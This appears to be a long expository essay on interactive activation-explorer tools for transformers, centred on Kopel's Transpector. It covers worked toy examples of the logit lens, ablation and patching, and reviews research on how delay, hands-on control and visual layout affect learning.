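# Interactive Tools for Exploring Transformer Activations, and Whether They Build Understanding

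## What activation explorers show and how understanding can be tested

An activation explorer is an interactive program that displays a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer and text position between receiving a particular prompt and producing its next word. Many explorers also let the user change some of these numbers and see how the output changes. Researchers use explorers to look for hypotheses about how a model works, and teachers use them to show beginners what happens inside a chatbot.

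The makers of these tools often claim that fast, visual, hands-on exploration builds intuition. To make that claim testable, this section defines intuition as the ability to predict correctly, before running the model, what a component does or what a change to it will do. Judging the claim requires knowing what the tools display and testing whether someone who has used one for an hour can make such predictions.

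### From text to a next-token prediction

Most of these tools display a decoder-only transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are the units in which the model processes text, and they are often smaller than words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool of the same name, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in one version of Llama.

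The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a viewer that shows these vectors in a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer. Several other explorers use a similar layout.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Researchers call the running vector at a token position the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Much of what an explorer can do depends on being able to split this sum into its terms.

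Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add to the stream. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. At every position it computes a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors. The better the current position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more weight that earlier position gets, and the weights sum to one. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. A mask blocks all later positions, so information flows only forward through the text. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. An MLP transforms the vector at each position independently of the others.

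After the last layer, the model normalizes (rescales) the vector and takes its dot product with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as Softmax(LN(h)W), where h is the final vector, LN the normalization and W the matrix of token directions.

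The model predicts the next token at every position, which surprises people who know only chat assistants. Only the last position has access to the entire prompt, so *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on all of the text. To write a longer reply, the program appends the chosen token and runs the model again.

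### Reading an activation

The oldest kind of display shows the attention pattern, using lines or shaded squares to indicate how much weight a head gives to each earlier token. These weights alone don't show how much each token contributes to the head's output, which also depends on the length of the token's value vector. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, but the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the second's has length 2. The first contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second a vector of length 0.4, which is five times as long. Zahedi and colleagues therefore rank source tokens in their viewer by weight times value vector length.

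The logit lens translates an intermediate activation into words by applying the model's final output step to it. In a toy model small enough to work by hand, the stream holds two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with the directions (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (0, 0) for "the". The model has no normalization, a simplification that Elhage and colleagues also make in their small models. At the last position, the stream starts at (0, 0.5). Head A adds (2, 0), and then head B adds (0, 1), so the final vector is (2, 1.5).

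The dot products give logits of 2 for Paris, 1.5 for Rome and 0 for "the". Raising *e* to those powers gives 7.39, 4.48 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 12.87, gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, so Paris is the toy model's most likely next token.

The logit lens applies the same final step earlier in the stream. After head A and before head B, the stream is (2, 0.5), and the lens gives Paris 0.74, Rome 0.16 and "the" 0.10. Before either head, it gives Rome 0.45, and Paris and "the" 0.27 each. An explorer would label the three cells, from bottom to top, Rome, Paris, Paris.

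Because the stream is a sum, a tool can also calculate how much each component contributes to a logit, which is called direct logit attribution. Head A contributes all 2 points of the Paris logit. The starting vector contributes 0.5 of Rome's 1.5 points, and head B contributes the other 1. In a real model, normalization complicates this calculation because it rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends on everything in it.

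Another way to read an activation is to look up its features. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to respond to one concept, and researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation as a combination of directions from a large dictionary, and it is penalised for using many of them at once. Researchers hope that each direction then stands for something a person can recognise. The explorer lists which features are active in a cell and how strongly. It shows each feature as a label, which a person or program wrote to summarise when the direction tends to respond.

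### Changing an activation

Examining attention patterns, lens readings or feature lists does not change the model's computation. Lincroft and colleagues call such techniques observational and contrast them with interventional ones, which modify an activation and measure the effect on the output. Ablation, freezing and activation patching are interventional.

Ablation removes a component's output, for instance by setting it to zero. Without head A, the toy stream ends at (0, 1.5), and Rome is the top prediction with probability 0.69. Activation patching replaces an activation with the matching one from a run on another prompt, such as one about the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower. If head A's output on the other prompt was (0, 2), the patched stream ends at (0, 3.5), and Rome gets nearly all the probability.

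| Run of the toy model | Final stream | Paris | Rome | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (2, 1.5) | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Head A ablated | (0, 1.5) | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Head B ablated | (2, 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Head A patched with (0, 2) | (0, 3.5) | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Ablating A and patching A both make Rome the top answer, but they test different things. The ablation shows what happens without A's push toward Paris. The patch shows that A's output changes with the prompt, and that this change alone is enough to flip the answer. A head may also never output zero on ordinary text, so a zero ablation can disrupt later layers for reasons that have little to do with the head's usual function.

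Freezing holds a component's output at a stored value while the rest of the model runs. In the toy model as described, freezing head B would make no difference, because B always adds (0, 1). Suppose instead that B adds (0, 1) only when the first number in the stream is above 1. The ordinary run gives the same result, but ablating A now also stops B from adding anything, so the stream stays at (0, 0.5) and Rome gets 0.45 instead of the 0.69 in the table. Freezing B at (0, 1) during the ablation restores the 0.69. Freezing therefore separates A's direct effect from its effect through other components, which is often what a researcher wants to know in a model with hundreds of heads.

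Some interventions are finer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) changes a few entries in the attention matrix, which alters how much one position draws on another but leaves the rest of the head unchanged. Steering adds a direction to the activations in an adjustable amount. Huang and colleagues list it as a separate mode of interaction, alongside inspecting and editing.

### A readable word may play no part in the answer

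In the toy model, the logit lens after head A and the ablation of head B give identical numbers only because B is the last component. In a real model, reading activations and intervening on them can give very different results, as a clear example from Zahedi and colleagues shows.

They gave Gemma-3-4B-it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They read the grid with the logit lens and with a Jacobian lens, which first estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the output on average. With the Jacobian lens, a heatmap shows "Texas" both at the Dallas token from layer 6 and at the last token from layer 23.

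They then swapped Texas for California at the Dallas token, at layer 21, which changed the answer to Sacramento. The same kind of swap produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of American cities, but in at most 8% of pairs when made at the last token. They conclude that the model uses the state at the city token and not at the last one. That is slightly too strong, since the last-token swap did change the answer to the Dallas question, to "California". The swaps do show that the model does not work out the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the last token. The evidence is also limited to one small model and 25 American questions, all of which the model already answered correctly.

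A display can also give users no hint of information that the model is using. On prompts asking for an antonym, the Jacobian lens ranked the word in question only about 200th at that word's own position in an early layer. Yet copying the whole cell from a prompt with a different word changed the answer to that word's antonym in 80% of cases. What a user sees also depends on the lens. On the American questions, the state appeared at the city token from layer 7 with the Jacobian lens, but only from about layer 22 with the logit lens.

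Someone who learns to read a heatmap fluently may still know very little about what the model will do when the value in a cell changes. Any test of understanding has to distinguish between these two abilities.

### Five ways to test understanding

The most common test is a factual quiz. In *Transformer Explainer*, a study of a browser tool for beginners, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked seven multiple-choice questions, including why a transformer uses multiple attention heads. Lincroft and colleagues asked thirteen, with four options each, on topics such as whether a model writes its reply token by token and what text it takes as input. A quiz is easy to score, and everyone can take the same one whichever tool they used. It shows whether people have learned the basics they need to make sense of the display.

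This kind of quiz is a weak measure of intuition. None of the thirteen questions is about what an edit to an activation would do. The closest question in either quiz is the one by Cho and colleagues about temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the final probabilities without changing the model's internals. Wording can also determine the result. In one of the thirteen questions, three of the four options, including the correct one, mention the model's "weights", a term that only one of the two tools in that study taught. A person can have the right idea and still fail such a question, or can recite that head outputs add up without being able to use the fact.

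Asking people to predict the result of an intervention they have not seen comes closest to the definition. For example, someone who has studied the table above could be asked which token leads if both heads are ablated. A user who has memorised "A is the Paris head, B is the Rome head" would get the same marks on most quizzes as one who has grasped that the stream is a running sum. On this question, the first user will expect a three-way tie, while the second will remember the starting vector (0, 0.5) and correctly answer Rome, which has a probability of 0.45.

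A prediction test should use interventions that are new to the participant, or it measures memory, so the experimenter should log what each participant has run. It also needs a baseline, because if most edits in the test leave the answer unchanged, a participant can score well without any insight by always guessing "nothing happens". Asking for probabilities as well as the top answer helps distinguish a vague sense of an effect's direction from a good estimate of its size. Even a high score shows intuition only about the model and type of edit tested.

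In a transfer test, people work with a model they have not explored, which separates knowledge of transformers from familiarity with one set of pictures. Zahedi and colleagues found that, on country-and-capital questions, one type of edit at the last token starts to work reliably at layer 28 of 34 in the main model, and at layer 21 of 26 in a pilot on a smaller Gemma. The layer number differs, but in both models the edit starts to work about four fifths of the way up. New prompts can be just as hard as new models. The same model that showed the state before the capital for American cities mostly showed no such order for cities elsewhere, so a sensible prediction from the first set would have been wrong on the second. Failure at transfer is therefore difficult to interpret. The person may have understood the first model and met a second that works differently, so an experimenter would want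 to know how experts do on the same items before blaming the tool.

Experimenters can test retention by repeating any of the other tests after days or weeks. This matters because interactive tools make ideas vivid, which could raise scores only briefly. Cho and colleagues and Lincroft and colleagues tested people immediately after a single session, and both teams acknowledge that their results don't show whether people retained what they learned or could transfer it. Delayed tests have problems too, because people may drop out, read about the subject in the meantime, or remember the quiz answers without understanding the subject.

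Participants can also rate their own understanding. Lincroft and colleagues had people rate statements of the form "I could explain ..." on a five-point scale. These ratings are useful because someone who feels lost will probably stop using the tool. But they measure confidence, which can differ from performance, as it did for the people in Cho and colleagues' study who learned from a video. Self-ratings are much more useful alongside a prediction test, because researchers can then see whether people know which of their predictions to trust. Enjoyment, ease of use and trust in the tool are even less direct measures of understanding, and high scores on them are not evidence that a user can say what head A does.

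### Learners and researchers

Success with these tools means different things for experts and lay users. Huang and colleagues examined existing interfaces to model internals and found that most serve expert auditors and few serve lay users. Teaching tools are for people who have never seen an attention head, and they succeed if those people understand how a model produces text well enough to make some correct predictions. The teacher already knows the facts being taught, so an experimenter can write an answer key.

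A researcher is looking for something nobody knows yet, so there is no answer key, and a hunch has to be judged by whether it survives a proper test. Zahedi and colleagues describe noticing a pattern on one prompt in the viewer, such as a state that was readable at a token where edits had no effect, turning it into a hypothesis, and running the same edit across many prompts with random edits as a control. Iteration time, the wait between having an idea and seeing the result of testing it, was short. On a laptop, a prompt took one to four seconds and an edit four to six. This is decent evidence that a viewer can help people who built it and know the field form good hypotheses. It doesn't show that the viewer works better than a script, because they ran no user study and did not count the hunches that failed.

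A researcher who forms a wrong impression from one prompt also loses only a few minutes, since the sweep over many prompts will expose it. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a learner may never look beyond that one prompt. If a patch leaves the output unchanged, a researcher concludes that the relevant information is probably somewhere else and tries another cell. A learner may suspect a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool, and has no obvious way to tell which.

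## Transpector and the case for fast, spatial exploration

Rob Kopel, a developer who posts online as r0bk and robkop, built Transpector for both learners and researchers. He announced it on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in *A push towards interactive transformer decoding* (May 31, 2023). He wrote that he had found it hard to get into alignment research and build intuition for it. He believed the tool could speed up the analysis of transformers and make the field easier to enter.

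### How the tool works

Transpector is a Python package that runs from the command line and opens in a browser. PyPI's *Transpector* page describes a menu with every model that TransformerLens supports. Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens as a Python library for examining GPT-style models, puts the number of supported models at more than 40 in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*.

The main view is a map of the chosen model, with the residual stream as its backbone. The attention and MLP layers branch off the stream and add their outputs back to it, much as in Anthropic's diagrams of transformer circuits. Each attention head has its own view, which shows its attention pattern over the prompt text and has controls to freeze or ablate the head.

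A Jupyter notebook sits next to the map, where the user can write and run Python code in small blocks. The notebook and the map share one running copy of the model because Transpector starts the map's server inside the notebook's Python process. If the user adds a hook, a short function that replaces an activation while the model runs, the map shows the changed results at once. Nanda warns that hooks in TransformerLens stay in place until someone removes them, so a forgotten hook could presumably keep altering the map after the user has moved on to another question.

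The design works best for attention, which can be shown as a grid of weights between tokens. MLPs have no equally obvious picture. Kopel asked readers what an MLP view should show, and the to-do list on the project page includes three tentative ideas, one of which is dictionary learning.

The package seems to have been active only briefly. It reached version 0.1.6, and an undated Ecosyste.ms record for *transpector* lists its first and latest releases as both about a year old, so they probably came within a few months of each other. Kopel may have changed the code later without releasing a new version. In May 2026 the project had 36 stars and was still pinned to his GitHub profile, R0bk.

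### An illustrative session: finding an induction head

The following session is illustrative; Kopel did not record it. It uses Transpector's controls, but its findings come from experiments that other people ran in code with TransformerLens.

An induction head helps a model continue a sequence that has appeared before. If the current token occurred earlier in the text, the head attends to the token that followed it there and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

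Suppose a user picks gelu-2l, a two-layer model, and enters "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex". The likely next word is "Hart". The example comes from the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, which first tries it on GPT-2 small. In that model, information about the last name reaches the final position over several layers, mostly around layer 10, which makes it hard to tell which step matters, whereas in gelu-2l the information reaches that position in a single layer.

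The user opens the views for the second layer and checks where each head attends from the last token, the second "Alex". Head 1.6 attends to "Hart". (Numbering starts at zero, so this is the seventh head in the second layer.) Head 0.2, in the first layer, has already copied information about "Alex" one position to the right, into the vector at "Hart", so the query at the second "Alex" matches the key at "Hart". Head 1.6 then copies the last name to the end of the text. A single layer of attention could not do this, because heads in the same layer cannot use one another's output.

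Next, the user ablates head 1.6 and compares the predictions. "Hart" should become much less likely, though it may not disappear, since head 1.1 also adds some information about the last name. Checking the probability of "Hart" itself helps, because GPT-2 small ranked it only fourth, behind several verbs, and someone who watched only the top word could miss the effect.

The user can then test the explanation involving the first layer by freezing a head's output. Ablating head 0.2 should also make "Hart" less likely. If the prediction recovers when the user freezes head 1.6 at its ordinary output, head 0.2 must affect the answer mainly through head 1.6.

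Parts of this small model are still unexplained. The tutorial's author suspects that head 0.1 also helps by recording, at the second "Alex", the position of the first, but has not confirmed this. The author also could not work out from the attention pattern what head 1.1 was doing.

A sentence about a person also can't show whether the head handles only names, but a random sequence repeated once can. Nanda draws 50 tokens at random from a set of 9,000, repeats them in the same order and measures GPT-2 small's loss at each position. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Because the first 50 tokens are random, even the best possible guesser would average a loss of ln 9,000, or about 9.1, on them. At the halfway point, the model's predictions go from terrible to very good. Each token in the second half has its earlier copy 50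 places back, and an induction head attends to the token after that copy, 49 places back, which produces a diagonal stripe in the attention grid.

Ablating a head can raise the loss a lot even if it isn't an induction head. When Nanda ablated one first-layer head of GPT-2 small on an ordinary sentence, the loss rose from 3.999 to 5.453, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 1.8% to 0.4%. That head cannot be an induction head, because it has no earlier layer to draw on. Ablating an induction head should make predictions worse in the second half of a repeated sequence and leave those in the first half about as bad as before.

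A head that passes this test may still do other things on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool for attention heads, modelled on displays that show how a component activates across a wide range of text.

### Kopel's case and the evidence for it

In a Hacker News thread about Transpector, Kopel argued that these models have too many dimensions for anyone to understand them from the ground up. So he wanted to make iteration as fast as possible, lay the components out in space and let people play with them.

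Every vector in GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers, and Kopel notes on the project page that the groups who had decoded circuits by then needed a great deal of knowledge, experience and time. If deriving what a component does is that hard, trying things out makes sense. But this reasoning supports experimenting much more than it supports the map. The map shows that head 0.2 comes before head 1.6, but it doesn't make the 768 numbers that pass between them any easier to read.

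Researchers can also experiment quickly without a visual tool. Nanda designed TransformerLens to make iteration as fast as possible, so that research would feel like play. In his notebook, ablating a head takes one short function and one call to the model. The case for Transpector therefore needs evidence that its map and controls add something to the underlying library.

For some questions, code is much faster than clicking. To find out where GPT-2 small holds the last name, the tutorial patches the residual stream at 12 token positions and 13 depths, one at a time, which takes 156 runs. A loop does them all and plots the results in a single picture. Someone working by hand at five seconds per patch would need 13 minutes and have to keep track of the results.

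Kopel concedes much of this. He does not believe that most decoding work (reconstructing the algorithms inside a model) fits into prebuilt visuals, so he put the notebook next to the map. If users do well in a test of the tool, the notebook may therefore be the reason. Beginners who cannot program can use only the prebuilt visuals, which by Kopel's estimate suit less than half of the work.

His second aim was to "industrialise" the search for circuits. Standard tools would make it routine to find, analyse and explain them, and might eventually allow people to automate the process. This aim could be achieved without the first. If a program found the circuits, researchers would have many more of them but might not get better at predicting what an ablation will do.

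Kopel's evidence that Transpector builds intuition is informal. He says it helped him build his own intuition and quickly build up other people's. He reports no test and no comparison with people who learned another way. His own case is hard to interpret, because writing a program that displays attention patterns correctly is a good way to learn what they are. With the others, his explanations may have helped as much as the display did. He also announced the tool early, when it had only just become good enough for him to start decoding his own toy models. The to-do list includes replicating published research with Transpector, which would help test its value to researchers, but not whether it teaches anyone.

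### Three hypotheses and how they could fail

Kopel's claim combines speed, layout and manipulation, and an experimenter can vary each of them separately. Each experiment should measure how well people predict the results of edits they have not seen.

The speed hypothesis is that people learn to predict better when results appear sooner. To test it, an experimenter could give two groups the same version of Transpector but add a delay before each result for one group, perhaps 20 seconds. If both groups predicted equally well after an hour, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If the fast group did better, the reason might be that it ran more edits, so a second comparison should give both groups the same number of edits. If the advantage then disappeared, that would mean speed helps only by allowing more practice. The slow group might even predict better, if waiting leads people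 to think about what they expect to see.

To test layout, one group would use the map and the other a plain list of the same components, with identical attention views, controls and waiting times. The map should help most with questions about order. For example, ablating head 0.2 can change where head 1.6 attends, but not the reverse. If the list users answered such questions just as well, the layout hypothesis would be hard to defend. This result is quite possible, since the label "1.6" already gives the layer. The map users might still find a head faster, but that would show that the map is convenient, not that it builds intuition.

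To test whether manipulation helps, a study should compare people who edit the model with people who only watch. Each person in one group would choose which heads to ablate and freeze, and a partner in the other group would watch a recording of that session at the same pace. Equal scores would count against the hypothesis. The first group might score higher because they can test whatever they are unsure about, but beginners may waste time on heads that do nothing on the prompt. A third group should therefore watch an expert's edits. If that group did best, a good demonstration would be more useful than free exploration.

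The effects may also depend on one another. Manipulation might help only when the tool is fast, since being able to ablate any head is of little use if every result takes a minute. Testing every combination of the three would require eight versions of Transpector and many participants. A simpler first study could recruit people who can program and compare the whole tool with TransformerLens in an ordinary notebook, using the same models and exercises. It would show whether Transpector has any benefit over the notebook, but not which part of the interface helped.

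## Earlier experiments on delay, hands-on control and visual layout

Researchers outside AI have studied speed, manipulation and layout separately. They have slowed down programs for exploring data, made puzzle moves take more effort, let students experiment with simulated markets and circuits, and animated algorithms. Most of these experiments did not measure whether people could predict the effect of a change they hadn't seen, so they test Kopel's claim only indirectly.

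### Half a second of delay

In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* (2014), Liu and Heer asked 16 people with data analysis experience to explore two data sets, one of 140 million US flights and the other of 4.5 million check-ins on a location-sharing service. The screen showed several linked charts. Moving the mouse over an airline's bar, for example, highlighted that airline's flights in the other charts, normally within 20 milliseconds. Each person explored one data set at normal speed and the other with an extra half-second delay before every highlight, selection, pan and zoom. Liu and Heer had first tried adding a full second, but people in their pilot study found the program unusable.

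Participants worked on each data set for up to 30 minutes, talking as they went, and Liu and Heer counted their remarks. With the delay, people made fewer observations (which needed only one state of the screen), generalisations (which drew on several) and hypotheses per minute. They also moved the mouse less and saw less of the data. But they did not stop earlier or ask fewer questions, which suggests they were still interested.

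Six of the 16 participants noticed no difference in speed between their two sessions, and 15 thought the delay had not influenced what they did. So a toolmaker can't learn much about the effect of speed by asking users, and a developer's own impression that fast iteration helped is no more reliable.

These counts are weak evidence about intuition. Participants did not have to check whether their findings were true, and Liu and Heer did not score the findings for quality. Someone who announced three wrong explanations in a minute would count as more productive than someone who worked out one correct one. More hypotheses are useful to a researcher who will test them, but they don't show that a learner has a more accurate picture of the system.

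Liu and Heer also report that people who had the delay in their first session made fewer observations and generalisations in the second, even though the program was now fast. If the delay caused this, a slow first session could leave people with poor habits. However, the statistical test in this design amounts to comparing the eight people who started with the delay to the eight who started without it, across both sessions. The result would look the same if the first group happened to be less talkative.

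The half-second delay made people highlight less, but it had no clear effect on how often they tried to zoom, which already took a second. Liu and Heer's explanation is that updates arriving within about 100 milliseconds merge into continuous motion. One participant said of highlighting, "This is like a nice movie here." A steering slider in an activation explorer could offer the same experience if the output changed as the user dragged it. The edits in Zahedi and colleagues' viewer take four to six seconds, so cutting a second would not make them feel continuous.

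The effect of delay also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior*, Battle, Crouser and colleagues (2019) asked people recruited online to find a picture of a dinosaur in a grid of 400 pictures, most of them birds. The grid contained two dinosaurs, and the pictures on the way to one of them loaded slowly, with delays of up to 14 seconds. When participants had no hint, or knew only which half of the grid to search, the delay had no detectable effect on which dinosaur they found first. When they knew the dinosaur was directly to the left or right, 19 of 20 people in the 14-second group found the fast-loading one first, compared with 10 of 21 in the group without delays.

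When Battle and colleagues repeated this last version with delays spread evenly between 0 and 14 seconds, the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant. In their pilot studies, a half-second delay made no difference. Their experiment also measured where people went rather than what they learned.

Still, a tendency to avoid slow actions could lead users of an activation explorer to read heatmaps far more often than they test ideas by making edits. Once the program has computed a heatmap, reading another cell takes no time, but every edit requires a new run of the model.

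### Costlier moves and better planning

Slowing people down can improve how they solve puzzles. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame, and the player slides them into the empty space until they form a target pattern. In a 1998 experiment, O'Hara and Payne made each move take more effort by having people type a command instead of pressing a key. According to Liu and Heer's summary, people planned more in their heads and solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

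A follow-up, *Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999), starts from the idea that people weigh the time and effort of trying something against that of thinking about it. It makes sense to just try a move that is quick and easy, but to plan more as moves become slower or harder. When O'Hara and Payne locked the puzzle for an extra four seconds with each move, people moved the tiles less and worked out more of the solution in their heads.

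Delaying information can have a similar effect. Waldron, Patrick and Duggan (2011), in *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving*, asked 36 people to arrange blocks to match a goal pattern. In the condition where the goal was hardest to access, people had to move the mouse and wait 2.5 seconds to see it. They relied more on memory and planned more before they acted than people in the other conditions.

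These results don't contradict Liu and Heer's, partly because the researchers measured different things. Liu and Heer counted remarks per minute, while O'Hara and Payne counted moves per solution. A faster tool will tend to score better on the first measure and worse on the second, even if its users learn just as much as users of a slower one.

Planning also works unusually well in the 8-puzzle because the rules are simple and the player knows all of them, so anyone can work out exactly what a move will do before making it. A beginner about to ablate an attention head has no comparable rules to reason from, so an extra 20 seconds may not help. A researcher who already suspects that head 0.2 in the small model affects the answer through head 1.6 could use that time to work out what should happen if the suspicion is wrong.

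This would suggest that delays do less harm to experts, but Battle (2017), a thesis on exploring large data sets, found that delays affected people more when they already knew the subject. This may be because someone who knows which question to ask next loses more by waiting. I expect both effects in an activation explorer, and we can't tell which is larger from experiments with puzzles or flight data.

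### What a sixty-fold speed-up buys

When a tool responds faster, people can run more trials, but they may think less about each one. If each trial takes *t* seconds of thinking and *w* seconds of waiting, a 30-minute session (1,800 seconds) allows 1,800 / (*t* + *w*) trials.

If a user thinks for 30 seconds per trial, a 60-second run allows 1,800 / 90 = 20 trials in 30 minutes. A 1-second run allows 1,800 / 31, or about 58. The program is 60 times faster, but the user gets less than three times as many trials. Even with no wait, the user would get only 60.

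| Thinking per trial | Trials with a 60-second run | Trials with a 1-second run | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 28 | 300 | 10.8 times |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 58 | 2.9 times |
| 2 minutes | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |

The more carefully people think about each trial, the fewer extra trials they gain from a faster tool. Someone who spends two minutes on each trial completes only 50% more. People who click every few seconds gain the most, and the puzzle experiments suggest that a fast tool encourages such rapid clicking.

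With 30 seconds of thinking per trial, the fast group learns more overall if each of its trials teaches more than about 34% as much as a slow one (20 / 58). That condition is easy to meet if the slow group does nothing during the wait. But if the slow group thinks while waiting, it gives each result 90 seconds of thought, compared with about 30 for the fast group. More trials would probably be better for finding which heads affect an answer, since one ablation per head gives a first indication. They may be less useful for explaining why a head affects it.

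*How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues, 2017) compared waits that differed by about this much. Twenty-four students explored three data sets for up to 12 minutes each. In one session, charts appeared after about 0.13 seconds. In another, they appeared after 6 seconds for half of the students and 12 seconds for the rest. In a third, a rough version appeared almost at once and became more accurate over the same 6 or 12 seconds.

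Students reported 1.48 insights per minute with the instant charts and 1.07 with the delayed ones, only 28% fewer even though the wait was at least 45 times as long. With the delay, they also saw 46% fewer of the possible charts per minute. Dividing the averages suggests, roughly, that they had about a third more insights per chart. This fits the idea that waiting leads to more thought per trial, but the screen had room for four charts, so students could study one while another loaded.

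One student said the delay "actually helped me to use the time to think", but added that it might keep people from making surprising discoveries by playing around. The insights were about equally original in all three sessions. As in Liu and Heer's study, the researchers did not check whether the insights were correct.

People using the charts that started rough had 1.36 insights per minute, almost as many as those using the instant charts, and the difference was not statistically significant. An explorer could use the same method for slow jobs. For example, it could fill in the grid for a 156-run patching sweep one cell at a time, so the user could start reading it or give up on it long before the last run finished.

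### Why free experimentation often fails

Teachers have long used simulations that resemble activation explorers. Students change the inputs to a model of something, such as an electrical circuit, a market or an influenza epidemic, then watch the outputs and try to infer how the model works. *Scientific discovery learning with computer simulations of conceptual domains* (de Jong and van Joolingen, 1998) reviewed experiments that compared such simulations with ordinary teaching, and found no clear advantage for the simulations.

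The results varied. A study in economics favoured the simulation, two on electrical circuits found no difference, and one in biology found benefits in only some comparisons. In one study of Newtonian mechanics, students who used a simulation after a tutorial were better at applying the rules than students who had only the tutorial, but no better than students whose tutorial included extra questions. In another, students who had only an unstructured simulation did worse than those who had a tutorial.

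De Jong and van Joolingen attribute much of this to the difficulty of experimenting well. Many students don't know what a hypothesis looks like. In a study of 91 mechanical engineering students, a hypothesis only had to name some variables and a relation between them, whether or not it was true. Students' written work of all kinds met such formal standards 42% of the time on average, and their hypotheses met them less often. In an activation explorer, "ablating head 1.6 makes a repeated surname less likely" would count as a hypothesis by this standard, but "head 1.6 is important" would not.

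Students also struggle to give up a hypothesis. In one set of experiments, they drew the wrong conclusion from 56% of the results that should have counted against their hypothesis. Sometimes they kept the hypothesis because they could not think of another. This is probably a bigger problem with transformers than with circuits, because a beginner who has just learned what an attention head is will have few alternative explanations for what one does.

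Learners also often look only for evidence that confirms their hypothesis. When researchers asked 179 students to state the purpose of each experiment they ran on a simulated epidemic, only about one in six experiments was meant to eliminate a hypothesis. A learner who thinks that head 1.6 copies surnames will naturally try more sentences with surnames, and the results may all fit that idea. Few would think to try a repeated random sequence unless someone suggested it.

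Many students change several variables at once and then can't tell which one made the difference. Someone using an activation explorer could do the same by ablating two heads and editing the prompt before looking at the output again. A fast tool doesn't prevent these mistakes and may only let people make them more often.

It also matters how closely the controls match the ideas students are meant to learn. De Jong and van Joolingen describe a comparison in which students found it easier to connect their actions with the theory when moving lenses or changing resistances than when using a simulated economy. Attention heads are probably closer to the economy, because a button labelled "ablate head 1.6" doesn't show that the head continues repeated sequences.

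Guidance seems to make a large difference. Summarising the research, van Joolingen and colleagues (2007) said that simulations without support had not been shown to benefit learners, whereas supported discovery had proved effective. The hypothesis that manipulation builds intuition should therefore specify what help the user gets. An experiment that gives people an ablate button and an hour of free time could easily find no benefit, even if the same button would help in a well-designed exercise.

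### What pictures of algorithms add

The best evidence on visual layout comes from computer science courses. An animation of a sorting algorithm might show numbers as bars that swap places until they are in order. Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko (2002) note in *A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* that such displays had not caught on in mainstream teaching despite their intuitive appeal, and that some people blamed the mixed experimental results.

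Shaffer and colleagues report in *Algorithm Visualization* that students consistently like algorithm visualizations and teachers nearly always view them favourably. Results from experiments on learning are much more mixed, with some showing improvements and others no significant difference.

Byrne, Catrambone and Stasko (1999) studied the effects of watching an algorithm animation and of predicting what the algorithm would do. Making predictions helped students learn, and those who made them from static diagrams did as well as those who watched an animation. This result is useful to people who build activation explorers because it suggests that some of the benefit of an animation comes from predicting what will happen next, which students can also do on paper.

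It also suggests a way to combine the advantages of fast and slow tools. An explorer could return results within a second but ask the user to write down a prediction first. If writing the prediction took 15 seconds on top of 30 seconds of thinking, a half-hour session would still allow 1,800 / 46, or about 39 trials. That is nearly twice as many as with a 60-second run, and every trial would include the kind of thought that a delay may not prompt. An experimenter could also use the predictions to track the user's intuition during the session.

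Kehoe, Stasko and Taylor (2001) argue in *Rethinking the evaluation of algorithm animations as learning aids* that novices have to understand how the picture corresponds to the algorithm before it can help them. Someone who doesn't know that a bar's height stands for a number will see only moving rectangles. Reading a grid of tokens and layers takes more knowledge, because each cell stands for a vector of thousands of numbers and shows a word that the model may never output.

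*Evaluating Algorithm Visualizations, Debuggers, and Execution Toward Helping Students Understand Code* describes a randomised experiment with 421 undergraduates that compared a visualisation with ordinary debuggers, which let programmers step through code and inspect its variables. This is fairly close to testing Transpector's map against a plain list. Students generally did about equally well with both tools, but the visualisation may have helped as the code became more complex.

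That hint is mildly encouraging for maps of transformers, which have many parts. But the visualisation was based on abstract tracing, a skill that experts use to follow code, so it may have helped by leaving out details rather than by arranging them well. None of these studies changed only where components appeared on the screen, and none compared a flat layout with a three-dimensional one. The evidence on layout is therefore weaker than the evidence on speed or manipulation.

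### How far the results apply to neural networks

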